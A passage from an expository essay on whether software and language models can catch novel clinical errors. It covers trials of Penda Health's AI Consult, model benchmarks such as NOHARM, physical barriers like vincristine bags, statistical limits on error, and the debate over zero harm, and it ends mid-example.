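Thomo, Koja and Elezi (2026), in *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*, criticise the English methods because they examine each indicator separately. They combine several indicators into one score for each Albanian doctor, though mainly to decide whose spending to review. They acknowledge that, without the results of those reviews, nobody can tell which method best finds truly inappropriate prescribing. The same is true of the English screening if the aim is to find clinical errors.

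### Missing reports and lost time

The NHS Improvement investigators asked only 22 easy-to-reach medication safety officers about insulin pens, but those 22 knew of as many affected areas as there were reports in the national system over three and a half years. Nurses who thought the practice was acceptable had no reason to report it. Reports were similarly scattered in the United States. Healio (2018) describes 138 that reached the Food and Drug Administration between January 2012 and May 2017, and cautions that this number doesn't show how common the error was.

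Missing reports delay the whole process. Suppose a new error happens 30 times a year across a country, staff report one in 20, and analysts need three reports before they recognise a pattern:

waiting time = 3 / (30 / 20) = 2 years

About 60 patients would experience the error in that time. If staff reported one in ten cases, the wait would fall to one year and the number of patients to 30. A region with a tenth of the population, working alone at the original reporting rate, would wait 20 years. This is the main argument for national systems. However, *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites a 2024 global report in which only 32% of countries and 60% of health care facilities took part in incident reporting and learning systems.

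Changing the rules after an error is recognized also takes time. The Never Event category came 14 months after the insulin alert, and EMA took a year to order the deletion of the text that allowed the practice. Some of this delay is reasonable, since regulators should check a problem before they change the instructions for a drug that millions of people use. A warning to staff can go out much sooner, as it did here.

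More flexible categories would shorten the search for similar cases. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of AI in patient safety, describes a reporting system that can file one event under several categories, while manual filing allowed only one. A pen report could then appear under "wrong device", "wrong dose" and "needle safety", where three reviewers could notice it. Hospitals could also have someone regularly read the reports filed under "other", where a new kind of error is especially likely to end up.

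None of this helps with events that nobody reports. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to look for safety events in the medical records themselves. For the insulin error, the record might show only that a nurse gave 20 units and that the patient's blood sugar later fell dangerously low. A careful reader could suspect an overdose, but would have to ask the nurse to learn about the syringe.

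## Do large language models catch errors nobody has listed?

A large language model can use written notes, which most other checking software does not. In the Pittsburgh study of outlier alerts, the software recommended heparin for a patient who was bleeding after heart surgery, because the doctors had recorded the bleeding only in their notes. A language model could have taken the bleeding into account.

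A language model can also flag a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose the misplaced heparin order was entered for a man whose notes show that he came in for a cataract operation, has never had a blood clot and will go home that afternoon. The hospital sends both the order and the notes to the model and asks it to look for anything unsafe. The model has learned from its training text what heparin is for, so it can reply that nothing in the notes explains the order and suggest checking that the doctor had the right record open. Unlike an outlier alert, this reply gives the pharmacist a reason to check the order.

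### What the model has already learned

The definition of a novel error is harder to apply to a language model. A rule-based system has rules to inspect, and a narrow model has training labels. A language model has no such list, and its training text probably includes textbooks, drug labels and case reports that describe thousands of mistakes. Medical writing discusses wrong-patient orders at length, so a model that catches one has applied existing medical knowledge, even if no programmer listed that error. The model may do much worse on errors that medicine has yet to describe.

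Training text can also contain the mistake. A model trained on the old insulin instructions, which let people draw the drug out of a cartridge with a syringe, might have failed to flag a note describing the practice. It could still have detected the double dose, but only if the note mentioned the insulin's strength and the syringe.

The prompt, meaning the instructions and background the hospital sends with each case, further narrows the search for errors. It may include a list of error types, a summary of treatment guidelines or examples of good and bad care. The best-studied system of this kind shows that the errors a model finds depend heavily on what the prompt includes.

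### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised year of practice. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based decision trees to its record system to remind staff how to treat some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work. But the rules covered few situations, and many errors in diagnosis and treatment remained.

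AI Consult, which Penda introduced in its current form in January 2025, checks every visit as the clinician types:

1. The clinician fills in a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on to the next.
2. The record system sends everything written so far, with a prompt, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, usually within a few seconds.
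4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and leave the plan unchanged. If they change the plan, the check runs again.

The green tick partly solves the blank-screen problem described earlier by confirming that the check ran, but it doesn't show which dangers the model assessed. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was still coming.

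Penda controlled the alerts mainly by rewriting the prompt, which contains facts about its clinics, a summary of guidelines and sample responses for each alert colour. Staff added examples to make missing vital signs trigger a red alert. When the tool raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, they made the prompt more lenient, although Korom and colleagues concede that the requests for fuller histories were not unreasonable. They also stopped the tool from suggesting tests the clinics couldn't do. These changes reduced the burden of alerts, but they also meant that staff had decided in advance to let some omissions pass.

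### What the red alerts found

One red alert concerned a two-year-old who had been vomiting. A blood test showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the clinician had diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. After the alert flagged the anaemia, the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis.

The same alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, which stayed in the record. A rapid test for the most common bacterial cause was negative, and the notes were inconsistent about whether the throat was inflamed. The diagnosis may still have been right, but a careful colleague would probably have asked about it.

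In two other published examples, clinicians removed a drug after a red alert. One was an antibiotic prescribed for a toddler who had diarrhoea but no sign of the parasites the drug treats. The other was a tablet containing a steroid and a sedating antihistamine, prescribed for a man with a cold.

All three mistakes are well known in medicine, and a programmer could write a rule for each, such as a warning when haemoglobin is low and no diagnosis mentions anaemia. AI Consult saved Penda from having to write these rules one at a time. Its guideline summary may have covered some of the mistakes, in which case the model was applying a written standard to a new patient.

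### Fewer errors on paper

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, although their totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The second column of the table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors than those without it, after a month of getting used to it. The last three columns show how often the physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so their visits had colours too.

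| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 10% | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 13% | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These are large improvements for software that costs a few cents per patient.

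The last column shows that physicians still found an error in a third of visits when the treatment ended green. For tests, errors were about as common after green as after red. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained one (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

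The physicians also judged written records. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, while those without it wrote about 490. A well-documented visit can earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

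In three of the 12 patient safety reports that Penda's staff filed during the study, AI Consult was running but failed to suggest a safer course. A clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, a pregnant woman received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester, and a positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* went unnoticed. Ordinary rules could have covered the last two. In the American pregnancy trial described earlier, rule-based alerts roughly halved the share of women who received unsafe drugs. A clinic that replaced its rules with a language model might therefore miss some errors that the rules used to catch, even if it caught many new ones.

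In three other reports, the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient left early, so no software could have helped. In the remaining six, AI Consult produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician had no access to it, did not see it or did not act on it.

### Did patients do better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026), tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

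The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians on an expert panel judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio is:

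(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The trial's adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which means fewer failures with AI Consult. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so it includes ratios above 1, which would mean more failures.

The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI Consult patients but only 9% of the control patients, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the AI Consult patients and 13% of the control patients. Such an imbalance can reverse a result, as an invented example with two clinics shows.

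| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool helps in both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined, because most of the patients seen with it attended the clinic with sicker people. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi, since the estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed. A few clinicians with many failures can raise a group's total, whereas the statistical model treats those failures as partly due to the individual clinicians.

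Even after adjustment, the trial did not show a statistically significant benefit, because the confidence interval includes 1. Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Several things could explain why errors fell in the first study but failures did not clearly fall in the second. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so most of the errors the physicians counted probably had little effect within two weeks. For example, a child who gets an unnecessary antibiotic usually recovers. During the first study, Penda also coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red alerts, but the second study added no such incentives. The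 second study also began four days after the first ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have recently used AI Consult for weeks and kept habits they had learned from it.

The trial did find better records. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so the panel may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's writing.

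### A thousand red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (494 definitely, 424 mostly), neutral in 4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel's 91.8% rating doesn't show what share of alerts found a real error (the PPV), because advice to record a missing blood pressure, for example, can be safe and appropriate even if the patient's treatment was correct. A review of red alerts also can't show how many errors were marked green.

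Both Kenyan studies tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because advice is of little use after the patient has left the room. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. A newer model would still have to answer before the clinician moved on and would still work from Penda's prompt.

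### What models leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice from more recent models, and now includes results from 2026. The test, called NOHARM, starts from 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Physicians also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should make no difference to the advice.

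For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission, while a score of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Software compares each model's written plan with the list.

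The main results cover 20 language models and four medical products that search reference sources before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. AMBOSS, which sells one of the products, reports that its own system had the lowest rate. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The models wrote their own plans rather than checking someone else's, so this is indirect evidence about error detection. Still, a model that leaves a vital test out of its own plan may also fail to notice when a doctor leaves it out. That share is probably somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues found that their grading software often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned advice to patients and follow-up, which a model or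 a doctor might treat as outside the question.

Every model did worse on the variants, which suggests that a model reviewing clinical notes could catch a mistake in one doctor's description of a patient and miss the same mistake in another's.

The way the team built the list also limits what the test can show about novel errors. Eight language models proposed the possible actions, and physicians then merged and reviewed them. If none of the eight proposed a necessary step, it may not be on the list, in which case omitting it would not lower a system's score.

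The same project included a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources without AI for two cases, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. GPT-5.4 is much closer to the models now in use than GPT-4o is, though newer models have since surpassed it.

Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than the leading models working alone. The physicians with access often left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so their plans and its suggestions each included things the other lacked.

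Wu and colleagues also had models review each other's plans, which is closer to what an error checker does. Reviews helped if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company checking their own work, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. Using models from different companies would help little with an error missing from medical writing as a whole, since the companies train their models on much of the same text.

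### Errors planted in notes

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested how well language models find planted errors, using pairs of notes about the same patient that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the correct note named the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* as the cause of an infection and the altered note named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The model saw each note separately and had to decide whether it contained an error.

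They counted a success only when the model got both notes right:

both-correct rate = pairs where the model flags the altered note and clears the correct one / all pairs

Deciding each note by coin toss would get both notes right in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Of the 15 models tested, 13 did worse than that.

The usual scoring method hides this failure. Researchers often report F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

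F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

A model that flags every note would raise an alert on every patient in a hospital. If half the notes contain an error, its sensitivity is 100%, its PPV is 50%, and its F1 is a respectable-looking 0.67, but its both-correct rate is zero.

When the models wrongly flagged both notes, they usually cited the altered sentence as evidence for the first note. They had found the relevant part of the text but did not tell the wrong version from the correct one. The same model could also flag too many notes in one language and too few in another.

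These models were small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and included versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Hospitals can run them on their own computers, which keeps patient data within the hospital. The results don't show how the far larger commercial models would perform.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) includes a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer releases have since replaced. The paper used software to improve the prompts for GPT-5 and Qwen3, and it claims the best results so far on MEDEC, a widely used collection of notes with planted errors. This suggests that the prompt affects what a model catches, but a prompt that works well on MEDEC's errors may not work as well on others.

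*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) describes another approach, which searches for earlier cases similar to the current note and adds them to the prompt. This should help most with errors that resemble past ones, because the search would find no close match for a new kind of error.

Somebody had thought of all these errors in advance, and Zhang and Beheshti gave the models a list of the error types in each collection. The public collections they used offer only pairs with substitutions, where a wrong statement replaces a right one, so they did not test omissions, which caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

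### Would a rule have caught it?

Korom and colleagues sort errors by the part of the visit in which they happened, and their physicians chose from a list of common failures such as an inappropriate drug or a missing referral. These categories don't show how many of the prevented errors Penda's old decision trees would have caught. The tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. The published reduction would be the same whether all seven were unnecessary antibiotics, which guidelines already cover and a rule could detect, or two of them were mistakes that no guideline mentions.

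The share of these errors that rules could have caught would affect what a clinic should buy. If it is nearly all of them, a good rule set might do the same job more predictably, though someone would have to write and maintain it. If it is only half, the language model would be finding errors that the clinic had no other way to detect.

The researchers who tested MedAware made this kind of comparison with the existing software. Penda could do the same with AI Consult, because it keeps the text sent to the model and the replies. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release such records from the trial, without patients' identities, within a year of publication. Researchers could then run the visits with red alerts through the old decision trees and a commercial set of drug rules. Physicians would review the alerts that no rule had raised, decide which identified real errors, and check whether any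 guideline described those errors. They could also review a sample of green visits to estimate how many errors both the rules and the model had missed.

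## Could automation bring clinical errors to zero?

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of Penda's visits that both the rules and the model had passed, and found no errors. A manager might then say that software had brought errors to zero. That claim could mean several things, each of which needs very different evidence.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| No errors of one named class | Nobody ever injects a certain cancer drug into the spine |
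| No errors of any class | Nobody makes any mistake, including kinds that have no name yet |
| No preventable harm | Mistakes still happen, but none of them injures a patient |
| Fewer errors than people make without the software | Treatment errors fall from 57% of visits to 49%, as they did with AI Consult |

If preventable harm means harm caused by errors, eliminating errors would also eliminate preventable harm. But a hospital could have no preventable harm and still have many errors that happened to injure nobody. Software can also easily do better than people while leaving an error in half of all visits.

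### Making the mistake impossible

The best evidence that errors can be brought to zero comes from physical barriers, and it covers only one specific kind of error at a time. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is meant to be injected into a vein and nearly always kills the patient if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Some patients need other cancer drugs, such as methotrexate, in that fluid, so when both drugs come in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. Pharmacies label vincristine with explicit warnings, but the warning isn't always on the syringe.

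The barrier is a small bag in which the pharmacy dilutes the vincristine to 25 mL for a child or 50 mL for an adult, which is too much fluid to inject into the spine. The bag works whether the doctor is tired, the label has come off or somebody has delivered the wrong patient's drugs. Unlike a rule, which has to describe the mistake, a barrier only has to block the final step, so it can also stop some errors that nobody has thought of.

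In a 2021 survey cited by the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits US hospitals, 94% of hospitals said they fully complied with using bags. The Food and Drug Administration had removed syringes from the drug's official instructions in 2020. The Joint Commission reports that the accident now happens less often in the United States, mostly because of this campaign, and that the remaining cases typically occur where staff still use syringes. It gives no counts and doesn't claim the accidents have stopped. In a 2015 international survey, 31.1% of cancer centres still used syringes for at least some doses. Their main reasons were speed and a fear that the drug would leak out of the vein during a longer infusion, though such leaks were very rare.

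An error at an earlier step can also defeat a barrier. Manufacturers can make spinal syringes with a connector that fits only spinal equipment, but *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* points out that someone could still prepare vincristine in a spinal syringe by mistake. The syringe would then fit the spinal equipment, so the connector would not prevent the injection.

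Software can block an action too. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering warfarin, which slows clotting, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. After 57.2% of the alerts, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

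An absolute barrier is safe only if the action it blocks is always wrong. The vincristine bag meets this condition because no patient needs the drug in the spine. Few prescribing decisions are always wrong, however. Some patients need warfarin and the antibiotic at the same time, and even the misplaced heparin order would have been correct in the other patient's record.

### If the software keeps improving

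An optimist can reply that software will learn to make these distinctions. The National Academy of Medicine commentary from July 2026 describes a future of "inherently safe" care, in which AI measures safety across the country, identifies risks before they cause harm and intervenes in real time. It calls this future aspirational and doesn't predict zero errors. It also says the overall rate of patient harm has changed little for decades.

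Steady improvement could still bring errors close enough to zero for most purposes. Suppose a hospital's software misses 1,000 errors a year and each annual update halves the number. After ten years, it would miss about one:

1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1

No published figures appear to show clinical errors falling on such a schedule, but nothing in the arithmetic rules it out. The result changes if the software can't detect some of the errors at all. If F is the number of those errors, and updates halve only the rest, the number missed after n years is:

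F + (1,000 − F) × 0.5ⁿ

With a floor of F = 100, the software still misses about 101 errors in the tenth year, and further updates barely reduce that number. So the optimist's case depends on whether such a floor exists and whether people can lower it.

### When two diseases look the same

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical findings, caused by disease A in 900 of them and disease B in the other 100. A doctor or model that knows only those findings cannot tell which patients have which disease. Diagnosing A every time gives 100 wrong answers, and no other method based on those findings can do better on average. Diagnosing A in a random 90% of the patients and B in the rest would be worse, with about 180 wrong answers.

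Carlos Gershenson, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, argues from this kind of overlap in The Conversation's *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (2025). Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the irreducible error, or Bayes error. To calculate it, we take each set of findings, find the share of patients who don't have its most common disease, and average over all patients:

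irreducible error = average of (1 − share with the most common disease)

If 70% of patients have findings that fit only one disease, 20% have findings that split 90 to 10, and 10% have findings that split 60 to 40, the irreducible error is:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 6%

*Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) also concludes that no yes-or-no classifier can be right every time when positive and negative cases overlap.

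The principle is certain, but the limit on accuracy is hard to measure because real patients rarely have identical findings. In *The Art of Misclassification* (2025), Franco, Febres and colleagues, including Gershenson, estimate it by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours in the data. If 24 of a patient's 32 nearest neighbours have the same disease, the best possible accuracy for that patient is about 75%. They then average these figures over all cases.

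The choice of neighbours strongly affects the estimate. If the comparison is so narrow that no patient has a neighbour with a different disease, the estimate rises to 100%. If it includes every patient, the estimate is just the share of the most common class. For a disease that 1% of patients have, the estimate would then be 99%, which a model could match by never diagnosing the disease.

On several real datasets, ordinary models did better than the estimated limit. One dataset rated cars based on six features, and a small decision tree could learn the ratings exactly, so the true limit was 100%. The estimate was well below that because a car's nearest neighbours often had a different rating. Franco and colleagues attribute most such failures to small datasets, and they say that choosing the right measure of distance is probably their biggest challenge. An estimate of this kind therefore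 doesn't prove that a hospital's software can't improve.

### What more data can change

The usual reply to Gershenson is that more data would separate the two diseases, which is right if it means more facts about each patient. A million more patients with the same findings would only confirm that 10% of them have disease B. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* makes this distinction and says that the remedy for insufficient features is to add more informative ones, because no classifier can make up for their absence.

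The new fact has to be informative enough to change the diagnosis. Suppose doctors give all 1,000 patients a test for disease B that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It comes back positive for 80 patients with B and 180 with A. A is still the better guess after a positive result, so the number of wrong diagnoses stays at 100. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% would miss five cases of B and produce 45 false positives, which halves the number of wrong diagnoses to 50. At 99%, ten diagnoses would be wrong.

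Better tests can therefore greatly reduce the minimum error rate, but they take time and can cause harm. A CT scan with injected dye can usually distinguish a clot in the lung from pneumonia, but it exposes the patient to radiation, and the dye causes allergic reactions in some people. Some labels are also inherently ambiguous. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* gives the example of a small letter "l" and the numeral "1", which look the same in many fonts. Similarly, when two physicians disagree about whether a prescription was an error, another blood test may not help.

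A wrong diagnosis is not always an error. A doctor who starts treatment for disease A, tells the patient that B is possible and arranges a follow-up has made a reasonable plan, even if the disease turns out to be B. The overlap argument therefore proves that some diagnoses will be wrong, but not that clinicians or software must make mistakes.

Software that looks for mistakes can't distinguish a wrong order from a correct one if the two look the same in the record. Suppose 10,000 heparin orders match in every recorded detail, and five of them were meant for another patient. The software can either flag all 10,000, with 9,995 false alarms, or miss all five errors. The record doesn't show what the doctor intended. If the ordering screen asked for the reason for the drug, and a doctor typed "clot in left leg" for a man with two healthy legs, the software could catch the error.

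### New products bring new mistakes

New products will make new mistakes possible, and better information about current patients doesn't prevent those mistakes. For example, misreading the dose in a double-strength insulin pen became possible only when companies started selling the pens, and order-entry software also introduced new errors.

Suppose a hospital's new drugs, devices and software bring in six new classes of error a year, and staff take an average of two years to discover and fix each one. The average number of unfixed classes at any time is:

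6 per year × 2 years = 12

Software that cut the two years to one month would lower the average number of active error classes to 0.5. That would be a large improvement, but if new classes arrive at random, at least one would still be active on about 39% of days. The number can stay at zero only if the hospital stops changing or finds every new class before it reaches a patient.

Software might also help with that by testing products before hospitals adopt them. The National Academy of Medicine commentary proposes simulating how safety policies would interact before anyone introduces them. A simulated ward could include nurses who use a syringe to draw insulin from a pen because they worry about needle injuries, but only if somebody had thought of that behaviour or a model had generated it. The same commentary warns that AI agents will create new dependencies between parts of the health system,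 so the checking software may itself introduce new classes of error.

### When a more sensitive detector causes more errors

Hospitals could also try to reach zero errors by setting the software to flag anything remotely suspicious. If the detector stays the same, this increases false alarms, which worsen alert fatigue and can lead a doctor to cancel or delay a correct order.

The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical hospital with 100,000 orders and 1,000 errors. It assumes that staff correct every error the software flags and that one in 20 false alarms leads them to change a correct order to an incorrect one.

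| Sensitivity and specificity | Errors missed | False alarms | Errors caused by false alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 99% | 200 | 990 | 50 | 250 |
| 95% and 95% | 50 | 4,950 | 248 | 298 |

The more sensitive setting misses 150 fewer errors but causes 198 more. If only one in 50 false alarms led to a wrong change, the more sensitive setting would be better, with a total of 149 errors compared with 220. The two settings are equal when about one false alarm in 26 leads to a wrong change. To choose between them, a hospital would have to measure how often its false alarms lead to wrong changes.

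This is an argument against raising the sensitivity of an existing detector. But a better detector, or the same one with more informative data, can catch more errors with fewer false alarms. Some safeguards, such as the vincristine bag, raise no alarms.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital does all this well, and pharmacists who check 10,000 orders find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of a clean record over n orders is:

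(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. For 10,000 orders, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 10,000 orders would be less than 5%. At 300 in a million, the American health system with 21.4 million orders a year would have about 6,400 errors a year.

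To bring the limit down to one in a million, pharmacists would have to check three million orders without finding an error. No finite number of clean orders would bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacists recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles from 300 to 600 in a million. A clean record is not evidence against a kind of error that none of them would recognise.

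The same 10,000 orders can be good evidence for a more modest claim, that wrong-patient orders have become rarer. In that health system, about 54 in every 100,000 orders appeared to be for the wrong patient, so we would expect 5.4 in 10,000 at a hospital with the same usual rate. If that rate had not changed, the chance of finding none would be only about one in 220.

One hospital cannot collect enough data to show that a very rare accident has been eliminated. CancerNetwork reports that nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave more than 1,300 doses of vincristine from bags in 12 months. Even if none of those doses was injected into a spine, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 430, using the rule of three for a 95% upper limit. Accidental spinal injections were probably much rarer than that even with syringes. A year without one therefore adds little to the case for bags, which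 rests mainly on the volume of fluid they hold.

### The chance that the next error is new

A clean record limits the total error rate. A hospital that does have errors on record can also estimate how often the next one will belong to a class it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is a simple fraction:

chance that the next error is of an unseen class ≈ classes seen exactly once / all recorded errors

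If a hospital has recorded 500 errors and 20 classes appear only once, the estimate is 20 / 500, or 4%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one error from the list. It would look new compared with the other 499 only if its class appeared once in the full list. This is true of 20 of the 500 errors, so an error picked at random has about a 4% chance of being new compared with the rest.

The estimate doesn't show how many unseen classes exist or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely staff sort the errors. If they file all 500 under eight broad headings such as "wrong dose", every heading may appear more than once, and the estimate would then fall to zero. The list could still be incomplete, because a class that accounts for 0.3% of errors has about a 22% chance of not appearing among 500.

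The method assumes that future errors will come from the same mixture as past ones, and in a hospital this often fails. Suppose a new type of infusion pump arrives and soon accounts for 10% of all errors, none of them in a class seen before. If the other 90% follow the old pattern, the chance that the next error is new becomes:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6%

The 500 old errors could not have revealed this, because the pump wasn't there.

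Fixing problems also changes the mix of errors. If 300 of the 500 errors came from one faulty rule that staff have since repaired, the remaining 200 still include the same 20 single cases, and the estimate rises to 10%. The hospital is safer, but a larger share of its remaining errors will be unfamiliar. Staff could base the estimate only on errors from the past few months, but a shorter list would make it less precise.

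The method also depends on errors being recorded, and the insulin-pen mistakes rarely were. It therefore estimates only the chance that the next recorded error will be of a new kind.

### The dispute over zero harm

Many hospitals and regulators aim for zero anyway, usually zero preventable harm. According to the Mercatus Center's *How Zero-Harm Policies Hurt Patients and Clinicians*, the US government's first National Quality Strategy set a zero-harm goal in 2011. But *Preventable harm*, a 2019 BMJ editorial, cites an estimate that health care harms about 12% of patients and that around half of this harm is preventable.

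The physician Tejal Gandhi is among the best-known advocates of zero harm. Press Ganey, a company that advises hospitals on safety, published her *In defense of zero harm*, in which she writes that she once found the idea implausible too. She now thinks that hospitals change little when they aim for slightly less harm, and that a seemingly impossible goal makes them rethink how they work. She accepts that they may never fully reach it. Gandhi, Stockmeier and Butler, in *Zero Harm 24/7*, call zero "the only acceptable goal" but add that the goal isn't perfection.

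*Changing the narratives for patient safety* (Pronovost, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) lists the belief that harm is inevitable among the ideas that hold back progress. Central-line infections support this claim. Doctors once put them down to bad luck, and a hospital that accepted its infection rate as normal would have had little reason to look for a remedy.

Eric Thomas, a physician and patient-safety researcher in Houston, is one of the main critics of zero harm as a goal. In an interview, *In Conversation with Eric Thomas about Zero Harm* (Thomas, Mossburg and Lee, 2024), he supports it as a value, since doctors have always promised to do no harm. But he argues that people should be able to measure a goal and know how to achieve it, and that hospitals currently lack the knowledge and money to prevent all preventable harm. In his experience, clinicians find the target insincere and demoralising.

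Thomas does support zero as a goal for specific events that hospitals know how to prevent. Some intensive care units go months or years without a central-line infection, and he thinks they should measure and celebrate this. Inserting a central line follows a predictable series of steps. He contrasts this with caring for a patient who has had abdominal pain for a week, which may involve blood tests, a scan, several drugs and a specialist, while the symptoms keep changing. Nobody can specify in advance how every step of that care should go.

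Other critics point out that avoiding treatment can also do harm. The Mercatus Center article notes that a hospital could achieve zero harm by providing no care. *Standards for practical intravenous rapid drug desensitization & delabeling*, a statement by allergy specialists, calls the target controversial in their field. A patient with a suspected allergy may react badly to a drug, but withholding it may deprive them of the best treatment. Counting only reactions would make the doctors who withheld the most drugs look safest.

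Thomas's most serious objection concerns reporting. If managers reward staff for reaching zero, staff may stop reporting harm or decide that it wasn't preventable. Suppose a hospital has 100 preventable injuries a year and staff report 40. The next year, it has 90 injuries, but staff report only 20% of them:

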